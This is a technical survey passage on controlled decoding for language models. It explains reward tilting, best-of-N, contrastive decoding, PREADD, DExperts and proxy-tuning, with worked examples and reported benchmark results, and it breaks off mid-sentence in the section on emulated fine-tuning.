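# Controlled decoding methods for steering language models at inference time

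## How a frozen language model can be steered while it writes

Controlled decoding is a family of methods that change what a language model writes without changing the model's weights. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Controlled decoding adjusts those probabilities with scores from a second model, called the guide. The frozen model is called the base model and is written π_ref in formulas. A guide might be a classifier that estimates how likely a half-written reply is to turn abusive, or a network that predicts how highly human readers would rate the complete reply.

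*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists contrastive and guided decoding among the main recent developments, alongside methods that only speed up generation. Activation steering is closely related, but it alters the model's hidden states rather than its output probabilities.

The difficulty specific to controlled decoding is that the guide has to score unfinished responses, while most human preference data describes finished ones, because people rate complete answers. Many of the differences between methods are in how they handle this, especially which partial responses they train the guide on.

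### From logits to tokens

The prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists is the prefix, s. For each prefix the base model computes one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit u. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π_ref(z | s) = exp(u_z) / Σ exp(u)

The sampling program draws one token z from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Tokenwise steering adds a number to a token's logit, which multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number before the softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

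Ordinary sampling already adjusts the model's next-token probabilities in a few ways. Suppose only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Temperature divides every logit by a number t before the softmax, and a t below 1 favours the likely tokens. At t = 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, which gives 0.625 and 0.375 for k = 2. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept changes from step to step.

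Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced incoherent output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to the tail of the probability distribution, where tens of thousands of improbable tokens together receive too much of the probability. They proposed nucleus sampling to address this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text by extending several high-probability partial texts in parallel, produced bland passages and repetitive loops instead.

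Temperature sharpens or flattens the base model's distribution over next tokens, and truncation removes the least probable tokens, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens that remain. Changing the ranking requires outside information, usually from a reward model.

### Reward models and best-of-N

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices:

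P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

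Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model by removing the final layer of a language model and training the model to output a scalar (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers from the training group 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the target is itself noisy.

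The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete responses from the unchanged base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs only samples from the base model, but it takes N times as much computation to generate them, and it also favors responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, tested it with three base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 512 stored responses for each of 1,319 test questions. As N grew, the reward of the selected response kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell. N therefore has to be chosen with care, but the method is still worth using. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*,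 proved that well-tuned best-of-N is statistically and computationally optimal, under mild conditions, when performance is measured by how often its responses win pairwise comparisons.

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far a method has moved from the base model π_ref. For a steered distribution π, it is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so it grows slowly, while the compute required grows in proportion to N.

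For a model that writes token by token, the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum in full. For guides, it matters that the average is over prefixes the steered model produces, not those the base model would have produced.

### The tilted distribution

Reward and KL divergence together give the objective behind most of the field. Fix a prompt x and choose a distribution π over complete responses to

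maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The number λ is the guidance strength. Many papers put a β or τ where 1/λ stands here. The solution is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) over all possible responses y, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Before this division, each response's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The result is called a tilted distribution.

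Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full, and it is short. Multiply the objective by λ and write out the KL term. The quantity to maximise is then the average under π of

λ r(x, y) − log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Since λ r is the logarithm of exp(λ r), the two terms merge into −log[π / (π_ref · exp(λ r))]. By the definition of π_λ, the product π_ref · exp(λ r) equals Z(x) · π_λ. Substituting that in turns the average into

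log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_λ, so the tilted distribution is the only maximiser. It also follows that any other π falls short of the best attainable value by exactly KL(π ‖ π_λ)/λ, an identity that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states. Scoring well on the objective is therefore the same task as sampling accurately from π_λ.

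According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), the formula returns the base model at λ = 0, and as λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses the base model can produce. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the mid-2000s, and treats its appearance in work on language models as largely a rediscovery.

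Fine-tuning approximates π_λ by changing the model's weights. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model being trained writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in small, bounded steps towards higher-scoring text. Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty at every token to keep the model near its starting point. PPO needs fresh samples throughout training and an extra network, called a value function, to steady its estimates. Liu and colleagues list the computation this requires among PPO's main limitations.

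DPO (direct preference optimisation), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Solving the tilted formula for the reward gives (1/λ) · log[π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on Z(x). That term is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is a loss that needs only preference pairs and the probabilities of two language models:

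−log σ( (1/λ) · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − (1/λ) · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

With PPO or DPO, a different reward or a different λ ordinarily means another training run.

### Why unfinished text needs a score of its own

Steering can target the same tilted distribution without changing the weights, but nobody can sample from it directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens alone. A large pool of samples can approximate the full set. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 8,192 base-model responses per prompt and reweighted each by its exponentiated reward. Generating that many responses per prompt is workable in a study but impractical in a chat service.

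Another option is to draw complete responses and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(λ r). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the running time of this method grows with the largest ratio between a response's tilted and base probabilities. Over H tokens, that ratio can reach 2^H even if steering never more than doubles the probability of any single token.

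Working one token at a time avoids the explosion, provided the right score is available. The tilted probability that token z follows prefix s is the total tilted probability of all responses that begin with s and then z, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Let A(s) be the average of exp(λ r) over the base model's completions of s. Collecting terms gives

π_λ(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · A(s, z) / A(s)

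The divisor A(s) is the same for every candidate token, so only A(s, z) affects the choice. Its logarithm divided by λ is the soft value of the lengthened prefix. With that as the score, the rule becomes

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(λ × guide's score)

or, in terms of logits, base logit plus λ times the score. Most methods of controlled decoding keep this form and differ in what they use as the score, which for some is the mean value, the plain average of the final reward over the base model's completions.

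The rule is easiest to understand when each response is either good or bad and the aim is to produce only good ones. A(s, z) is then the probability that the base model produces a good response when it continues from (s, z). For the three tokens from before, these probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a good ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
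| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 0.38, the base model's chance of ending well from here. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column, where the ranking is reversed. If the sampler steers only this step, the chance of a good ending rises from 0.38 to 0.64. If it steers every step using the exact chances of a good ending, every response ends well.

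In the exponential form, the score in this example is the logarithm of the chance, and λ is 1. Setting λ = 2 squares the chances, which gives probabilities of about 0.02, 0.31 and 0.67 and raises the KL divergence for this step from 0.34 to 0.75.

The example assumes the chances in its third column, but in practice they have to be estimated. One way is to have the base model finish the text many times from each candidate token, but doing so at every step would take far more computation than best-of-N. Developers instead train a guide to predict the outcome, often by regression on completed samples from the base model, as Rohatgi and colleagues describe.

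An ordinary reward model is trained to rate complete answers, so it can't serve as the guide without changes. A reply that stops after "The capital of Australia is" is a poor answer, even though nearly all of its likely continuations may be good. Training a guide on prefixes leaves another problem if the prefixes come from the base model's own samples. In the example, the base model picks the third token one time in five, while the steered model picks it almost half the time. The guide has therefore had relatively little training on the text that follows the token that the steered model picks most often.

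### Telling the methods apart, and what steering costs

Methods differ in what they use as the guide, what text its developers trained it on, and how its scores affect sampling. The guide may be a pair of language models, a classifier, a value function or a reward model. Its training text may be whole responses, prefixes cut from them, or new completions sampled from a model (rollouts). A method may use the scores to shift the logits at every token (tokenwise guidance) or to pick the best of several sampled stretches of text (blockwise guidance).

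The first reason to steer a model rather than fine-tune it is that fine-tuning requires access to its weights. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note that owners of proprietary models withhold the weights, and that fine-tuning is expensive and can overwrite what a model already knows. They acknowledge that adapter methods can reduce the computation considerably, but these methods still require data and access to the weights.

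The user can also adjust the steering for each request by raising or lowering λ, or by adding the scores of several guides with separate weights. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined a guide for helpful and harmless dialogue with one that held response length down. The shorter replies lost some of the gain in helpfulness, but changing the balance took no retraining.

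Tokenwise steering does not need the base model's weights, but it does need its logits, or at least its token probabilities. Schweisthal and colleagues describe the typical commercial interface as returning only text, which is enough for best-of-N but not for tokenwise steering.

The other drawback is that steering adds computation to every response, whereas fine-tuning adds none once training is over. The tokenwise method of Mudgal and colleagues adds one call to the guide per token. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the guide from the same small model that served as the base, so guidance roughly doubles the computation. A guide that outputs only one number for each text it reads needs even more, because it has to evaluate every candidate token separately. This is impractical with tens of thousands of candidates, so the guide scores only the base model's k most likely tokens (the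 top-k).

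## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model's preferences

Small language models make the same kinds of mistakes as large ones, such as repeating themselves and drifting off the subject, but they make them more often. Contrastive decoding uses this difference to steer the large model. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran two models on the same text: a large "expert", which is the base model, and a small "amateur" from the same family. A candidate token z after the prefix s gets the score

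score(z | s) = log p_expert(z | s) − log p_amateur(z | s)

The score is positive when the expert gives the token a higher probability than the amateur does. The two models must share a vocabulary so that every token has a probability under both, but they need no further training.

The sum of these scores over a response is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the whole text. Li and colleagues checked on Wikipedia passages whether this difference favours good writing. The average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text, −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for the human-written original, so a search for the most probable text would favour repetition. The difference between the models reversed the order, averaging 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for human text, though the gap between the last two was small.

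The original method uses beam search rather than sampling. It keeps five partial texts at each step and looks for a text with a high total score.

### Why the method needs a plausibility constraint

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and a ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose the two models assign these probabilities to three of the possible next tokens:

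| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Expert ÷ amateur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name the text keeps repeating | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| A new and relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 1.39 |
| A stray piece of computer code | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 | 4.61 |

The expert gives the piece of code a probability of only 0.0001, but the code has by far the highest score because the amateur's probability for it is a hundred times smaller. The plausibility constraint removes such tokens by keeping only those whose expert probability is at least a fraction α of the expert's highest probability at that step. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, which puts the cutoff in this example at 0.05. The code falls below the cutoff, and the new fact has the highest score among the remaining tokens, even though the expert ranks the repeated name first.

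In one case, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, yet its score of 10.6 was far above those of the sensible continuations. Li and colleagues found that removing the constraint cut the MAUVE score of whole texts from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human-written ones, with higher scores for a closer match.

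The constraint also prevents errors when both models give the correct token a high probability. The word "unicorn" spans two tokens, and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its score is therefore close to zero, and many wrong continuations score higher. But no other token has enough probability to reach the cutoff, so "orn" is the only candidate left.

### Results on open-ended text

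For the main evaluation, Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories as prompts and generated 256 more tokens. Their experts were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two models from the OPT family, with 6.7 and 13 billion. The amateurs were the smallest models in each family, with about 100 million parameters. They weakened the amateur further by showing it only the last token of the prompt. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter expert on Wikipedia text:

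| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (always the most probable token) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Diversity falls when a text repeats sequences of two to four tokens, and coherence measures how similar the continuation is in meaning to the prompt. Contrastive decoding roughly matched nucleus sampling on the first two measures and scored much higher on coherence. Averaged over all settings, crowd workers who compared pairs of texts chose contrastive decoding as the more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling. For fluency the ratio was only 1.4, and for GPT-2 XL's stories they chose nucleus sampling more often, by 49% to 40%.

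The search contributes to these results. When Li and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities and sampled from them instead of searching, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Among GPT-2 models, contrastive decoding worked best when the largest expert was paired with the smallest amateur. Pairing a model with itself gave highly repetitive text, since identical models offer no contrast, and an amateur larger than the expert also made the text worse. But an amateur can be too weak. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that its mistakes are too unlike the expert's for subtraction to remove the right things. They also found that in summarisation, where even a small model's most probable text is of high quality, subtracting an amateur gave worse summaries than ordinary beam search.

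Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which needs only one model. Contrastive search takes the model's most probable tokens and penalises each one based on how closely its internal representation resembles that of any earlier token. Four graders read pairs of continuations for 150 prompts and judged which was more likely to be human-written. They chose contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the domain, and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Contrastive decoding had higher MAUVE scores, however, at 0.91 to 0.93 compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for contrastive search.

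Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences. Su helped invent contrastive search, so the comparison is not neutral, but the margin was wide in all three domains. Readers may therefore benefit more from a direct penalty on repetition than from a second model. The crowd workers' preference for contrastive decoding over nucleus sampling still holds because it does not depend on MAUVE.

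### Adjusting the strength, and a test on reasoning

Once a token has passed the cutoff, the original score takes no account of how probable the expert finds it. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the expert's probability in the formula:

new probability ∝ p_expert × (p_expert / p_amateur)^λ

This formula is the general rule for tokenwise steering, with the contrast as the guide's score. As λ grows, it approaches the original method, which chooses the token with the highest ratio. In the example above, the new fact's token starts with 29% of the two eligible tokens' combined probability. Its share rises to 49% at λ = 0.5 and 69% at λ = 1. The formula gives a proper distribution, so it works for sampling as well as search.

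O'Brien and Lewis tested contrastive decoding on GSM8K, with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. Greedy decoding from the expert alone solved 51.0% of the problems. Contrastive decoding solved 57.7% at λ = 0.25 and 56.8% at λ = 0.5, but only 44.6% at λ = 1.

How well an amateur works depends on its training as well as its size. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered accuracy to 49.9%, while the same model stopped a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. The contrast seems to help when the amateur lacks skills that models acquire late in training.

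The gains did not extend to every task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy stayed at about 10%, and on TriviaQA it fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. O'Brien and Lewis also sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems by hand. With contrastive decoding, the model skipped slightly fewer steps and misunderstood slightly fewer questions, but made eight arithmetic errors instead of four.

### What takes the place of a reward

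Contrastive decoding can score unfinished responses without training a guide on preference labels or rollouts, because both of its language models are already trained to predict the next token after any prefix.

Unlike steering with a reward model, contrastive decoding has no explicit goal. It assumes that whatever the amateur model does more often than the expert is a fault. That is reasonable for repetition, but if both models are equally likely to write an insult, the contrast does not penalize the insult.

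The contrast compares two probabilities for the next token alone, so unlike a soft value, it gives no information about how the response will end. Beam search partly compensates because it can abandon a partial text whose later tokens score badly, which sampling one token at a time cannot do.

*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) uses a prompt to supply the missing goal. It runs one model on the original prompt and on a version with an added sentence describing some quality of the text. The guide's score for a token is its log-probability with the sentence minus its log-probability without it. The method multiplies this score by a constant and adds it to the token's original log-probability. A multiplier of 1 is the same as ordinary prompting with the added sentence, a larger one exaggerates the sentence's effect, and a negative one steers away from the quality it describes.

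To reduce toxicity, PREADD added a sentence describing the text as threatening, profane or full of stereotypes, and used a multiplier of −1. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, this lowered the average toxicity score of OPT-6.7B's continuations from 0.375 to 0.299. FUDGE, which steers with a trained classifier, scored 0.355. Prompting the model not to write such text raised the score to 0.441, though the model had not been trained to follow instructions. On randomly chosen prompts, FUDGE scored 0.128, slightly better than the 0.134 for PREADD with the same fixed sentence. Human readers judged 44% of PREADD's continuations of toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 56% for the unsteered model.

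Pei and colleagues report that multipliers above about 2.5 or below about -2.5 tend to produce degenerate text, because the shift can greatly raise the logits of nonsensical tokens. PREADD samples from the whole vocabulary, with no plausibility constraint to exclude these tokens.

Developers can also choose amateurs that have the faults they want to remove. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, subtracted either the average log-probability that several amateurs assign to a token or a penalty that grows with the share of amateurs that rank it highly. When they replaced one of three standard amateurs with a model fine-tuned on informal writing, the formality score of generated Wikipedia text rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

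The gains in general quality were small. On news text, decoding with three amateurs scored 0.92 on MAUVE, compared with 0.91 for one amateur. Raters preferred the three-amateur version for coherence in 57.6% of comparisons but saw no improvement in fluency. Generation took nearly four times as long as greedy decoding with three amateurs and about twice as long with one. Sen and colleagues tested only GPT-2 and OPT models, which were already old by 2025.

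### Tests on newer models

Researchers have since contrasted two prompts to steer reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) steers Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. The small model processes the text so far under two instructions, one to go straight to the answer and one to double-check every step. The method multiplies the difference between the two sets of logits by 5 and adds it to the large model's logits. Only tokens in the large model's top-p set are eligible, which serves the same purpose as the plausibility constraint.

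On 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, this shortened the chain of thought by 31%. Accuracy, initially 70.8%, fell by 0.9 percentage points, which Luo and Chen treat as no change. Most of the reduction came after the correct answer first appeared, when the model would otherwise have kept checking. On two mathematics competitions, the method also removed 25% of EXAONE-4.0's reasoning text and 40% of Granite-4.2's, while asking for brevity in the prompt removed 8% and 14% respectively. The base model takes no part in the contrast, which is also true of DExperts and proxy-tuning, where the difference comes from fine-tuned small models.

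Some researchers studying vision-language models question whether the contrast causes the gains. According to *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), much of the improvement comes from the plausibility constraint, which makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) supports this with results from newer models. On a measure of how often captions mention objects that are not in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31.2 with ordinary sampling, 28.8 with a contrast against a distorted image, and 22.8 with greedy decoding. This objection does not apply to O'Brien and Lewis's GSM8K result, because they used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast.

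Running the second model also takes time. O'Brien and Lewis estimated only 3.25% more computation for their very small amateur, but the proportion is higher when the expert is smaller. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ran about 1.3 times as fast without its 1-billion-parameter amateur. They recovered the lost speed by having a light draft model propose several tokens, which the expert and amateur then check together. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast across three model pairs, without changing the distribution of its output. They also found that the expert's and amateur's log-probabilities for the top-scoring token differed by less than 0.25 at 64% of positions, so the contrast usually has little effect.

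Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, apply the contrast only where the model is least certain of the next token. Their amateur is the same model, given a copy of its own reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. On four mathematics competitions, the method improved the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by about 3% to 5%. Part of the gain may come from less random sampling, because the baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and subtracting a less certain distribution sharpens the model's own.

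## DExperts and proxy-tuning: adding the difference between two small models

Neither model in contrastive decoding is trained towards an explicit goal. DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts" (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), supplies one by fine-tuning two small language models, an expert on desirable text and an anti-expert on undesirable text. The expert in contrastive decoding is the base model itself, but in DExperts it is a separate and usually smaller model.

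All three models process the same prefix s, and each produces a logit for every possible next token. With u for the base model's logits, u⁺ for the expert's and u⁻ for the anti-expert's, the steered logits are

u + λ (u⁺ − u⁻)

The original formula has α in place of λ. A model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant, which the softmax cancels, so the same rule in terms of probabilities is

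new probability ∝ π_ref(z | s) × [p⁺(z | s) / p⁻(z | s)]^λ

For example, after the words "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a model fine-tuned on toxic comments assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his", so the formula lowers the probability of "her".

As in contrastive decoding, the ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny, and raising it to a power makes this worse. Suppose the base model gives a stray token a probability of 0.00002, the expert 0.0004 and the anti-expert 0.000001. The ratio is 400, and at λ = 2 the base probability is multiplied by 400², or 160,000, which gives a score of 3.2. A sensible token with a base probability of 0.4 and a ratio of 2 scores only 1.6. Liu, Sap and colleagues therefore apply top-k or nucleus truncation to the base model's distribution before they combine the logits. Tokens outside the base model's set get a logit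 of minus infinity, which no offset can undo. Truncating afterwards would not remove the stray token, because it would already be among the most probable.

### The detoxification test

In the main test, Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. The prompts were 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings, and each method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. DExperts used λ = 2. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the larger GPT-2 XL, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

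| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

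DExperts produced less toxic text than either PPLM or GeDi. PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to change the base model's hidden states, and GeDi uses a language model trained with class labels to compute class probabilities for each candidate token. With large experts, DExperts had about half the perplexity of GeDi. The small experts, with 124 million parameters, removed slightly more toxicity than the large ones but made the text less fluent.

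Most of the drop in toxicity comes from the contrast between the two models. When Liu, Sap and colleagues sampled directly from the non-toxic expert, the toxicity probability was still 0.464. A version with only an anti-expert, which uses the base model as the expert, removed most of the toxicity without any examples of non-toxic text, but its output was less fluent and less varied.

Human readers saw a smaller improvement. Comparing pairs of continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The automatic measure counts the worst of 25 continuations, while the readers compared continuations drawn at random, and most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless.

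The method needs little data. With 40,960 tokens of training text for each model, or about 650 comments, DExperts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Fine-tuning on that much text took about three minutes on one GPU. This makes it practical to build an anti-expert for a particular website's definition of offensive language.

A sentiment test shows what each model in the pair contributes. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned an expert on positive film reviews and an anti-expert on negative ones, then steered GPT-2 on prompts for which all 25 of its own continuations had been negative. DExperts made 36% of the continuations positive, compared with 27% for GeDi. The expert alone reached 44%, but it turned every subject towards films and its perplexity was 64, against 46 for DExperts. Steering away from the anti-expert alone made only 4% of continuations positive. Both fine-tuned models have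 learned to write about films, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared tendency and leaves the difference in sentiment. For the same reason, the researchers trained the toxicity expert on comments from the same source as the anti-expert's.

As in contrastive decoding, training the two models requires no labels for unfinished text. But both were trained on human-written text, and DExperts applies them to prefixes generated by a steered GPT-2.

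### Proxy-tuning: a small model before and after fine-tuning

The pair can also be one small model before and after fine-tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the fine-tuned version as the expert and the original as the anti-expert, and added the difference between their logits to the logits of a much larger model. This is meant to approximate the result of fine-tuning the large model directly. In their main experiments, they set λ to 1, so it does not need to be adjusted.

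They steered the untuned Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version as the pair. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
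| GSM8K (correct answers) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the chat model on average, but results varied widely by task. It closed only about half of the gap on grade-school mathematics and did better than direct tuning on open-ended TruthfulQA. The untuned model is also a very low baseline because it mostly fails to answer the question. The 7-billion-parameter chat model alone closes about 76% of the same gap, so adding the large model contributes only about 12 percentage points.

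Proxy-tuning may do better on TruthfulQA because direct tuning damages some of the model's knowledge. At 70 billion parameters, the proxy-tuned model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and gave informative answers only one percentage point less often. On the 13-billion-parameter model, truthfulness kept rising up to λ = 2, while informativeness peaked at λ = 0.4, possibly because stronger steering led to more refusals.

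Regrouping the terms of the formula shows when the large model can be expected to help:

u + (u⁺ − u⁻) = u⁺ + (u − u⁻)

The right-hand side starts with the small tuned model and adds the term in brackets, which is the difference between a large and a small untuned model. Contrastive decoding uses this same difference as its score. Proxy-tuning is therefore also contrastive decoding applied to the small tuned model, and it improves on that model only if the contrast between the two untuned models is useful for the task.

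On code, the steered models mostly did not beat the small expert alone. The expert was Code Llama 7B Python, which is Llama 2 7B further trained on a large amount of code. On CodexEval, a set of Python programming problems, proxy-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter base model's chance of solving a problem within ten attempts from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the expert reached 68.9% by itself. On DS-1000, a second set of programming problems, the steered 13-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% and the expert 53.6%. Even the steered 70-billion-parameter model beat the expert only on CodexEval, by 70.7% to 68.9%. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. Anyone considering proxy-tuning should first check how well the small tuned model does alone, since it also takes much less compute to run.

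The results were better with experts fine-tuned on one narrow task. A 7-billion-parameter expert trained on GSM8K solved 40.6% of the test problems, the 70-billion-parameter model steered by it solved 53.9%, and the large model solved 67.9% when fine-tuned directly. The expert had also learned to put four hash symbols before its final answer, which the untuned model almost never does. More than 99.7% of the steered model's solutions included this marker. Proxy-tuning can produce it because it adds an offset to every token in the vocabulary, whereas DExperts' truncation would often remove such an unlikely token.

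LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training only a small number of added weights, is the natural alternative to proxy-tuning for anyone with access to the base model's weights. At 70 billion parameters, LoRA did better on both tasks, scoring 63.0% on GSM8K and 75.3% on TriviaQA, where proxy-tuning scored 62.7%. But training LoRA at that size took about 15 times as long as fully fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter expert used in proxy-tuning. At 13 billion parameters, proxy-tuning scored higher on GSM8K, with 43.9% to LoRA's 32.4%.

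On the four instruction-following tests, proxy-tuning changed the base model's most probable next token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, most often near the start of a response. In mathematical solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 to the right, so it contributed more to setting up a calculation than to stating the result.

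### Why the difference acts as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrived at the same formula from the theory of reward maximisation. They call the method emulated fine-tuning. Like DPO, it expresses a reward as the log-ratio of two models, here any fine-tuned model π_ft and the model π_ref that it started from:

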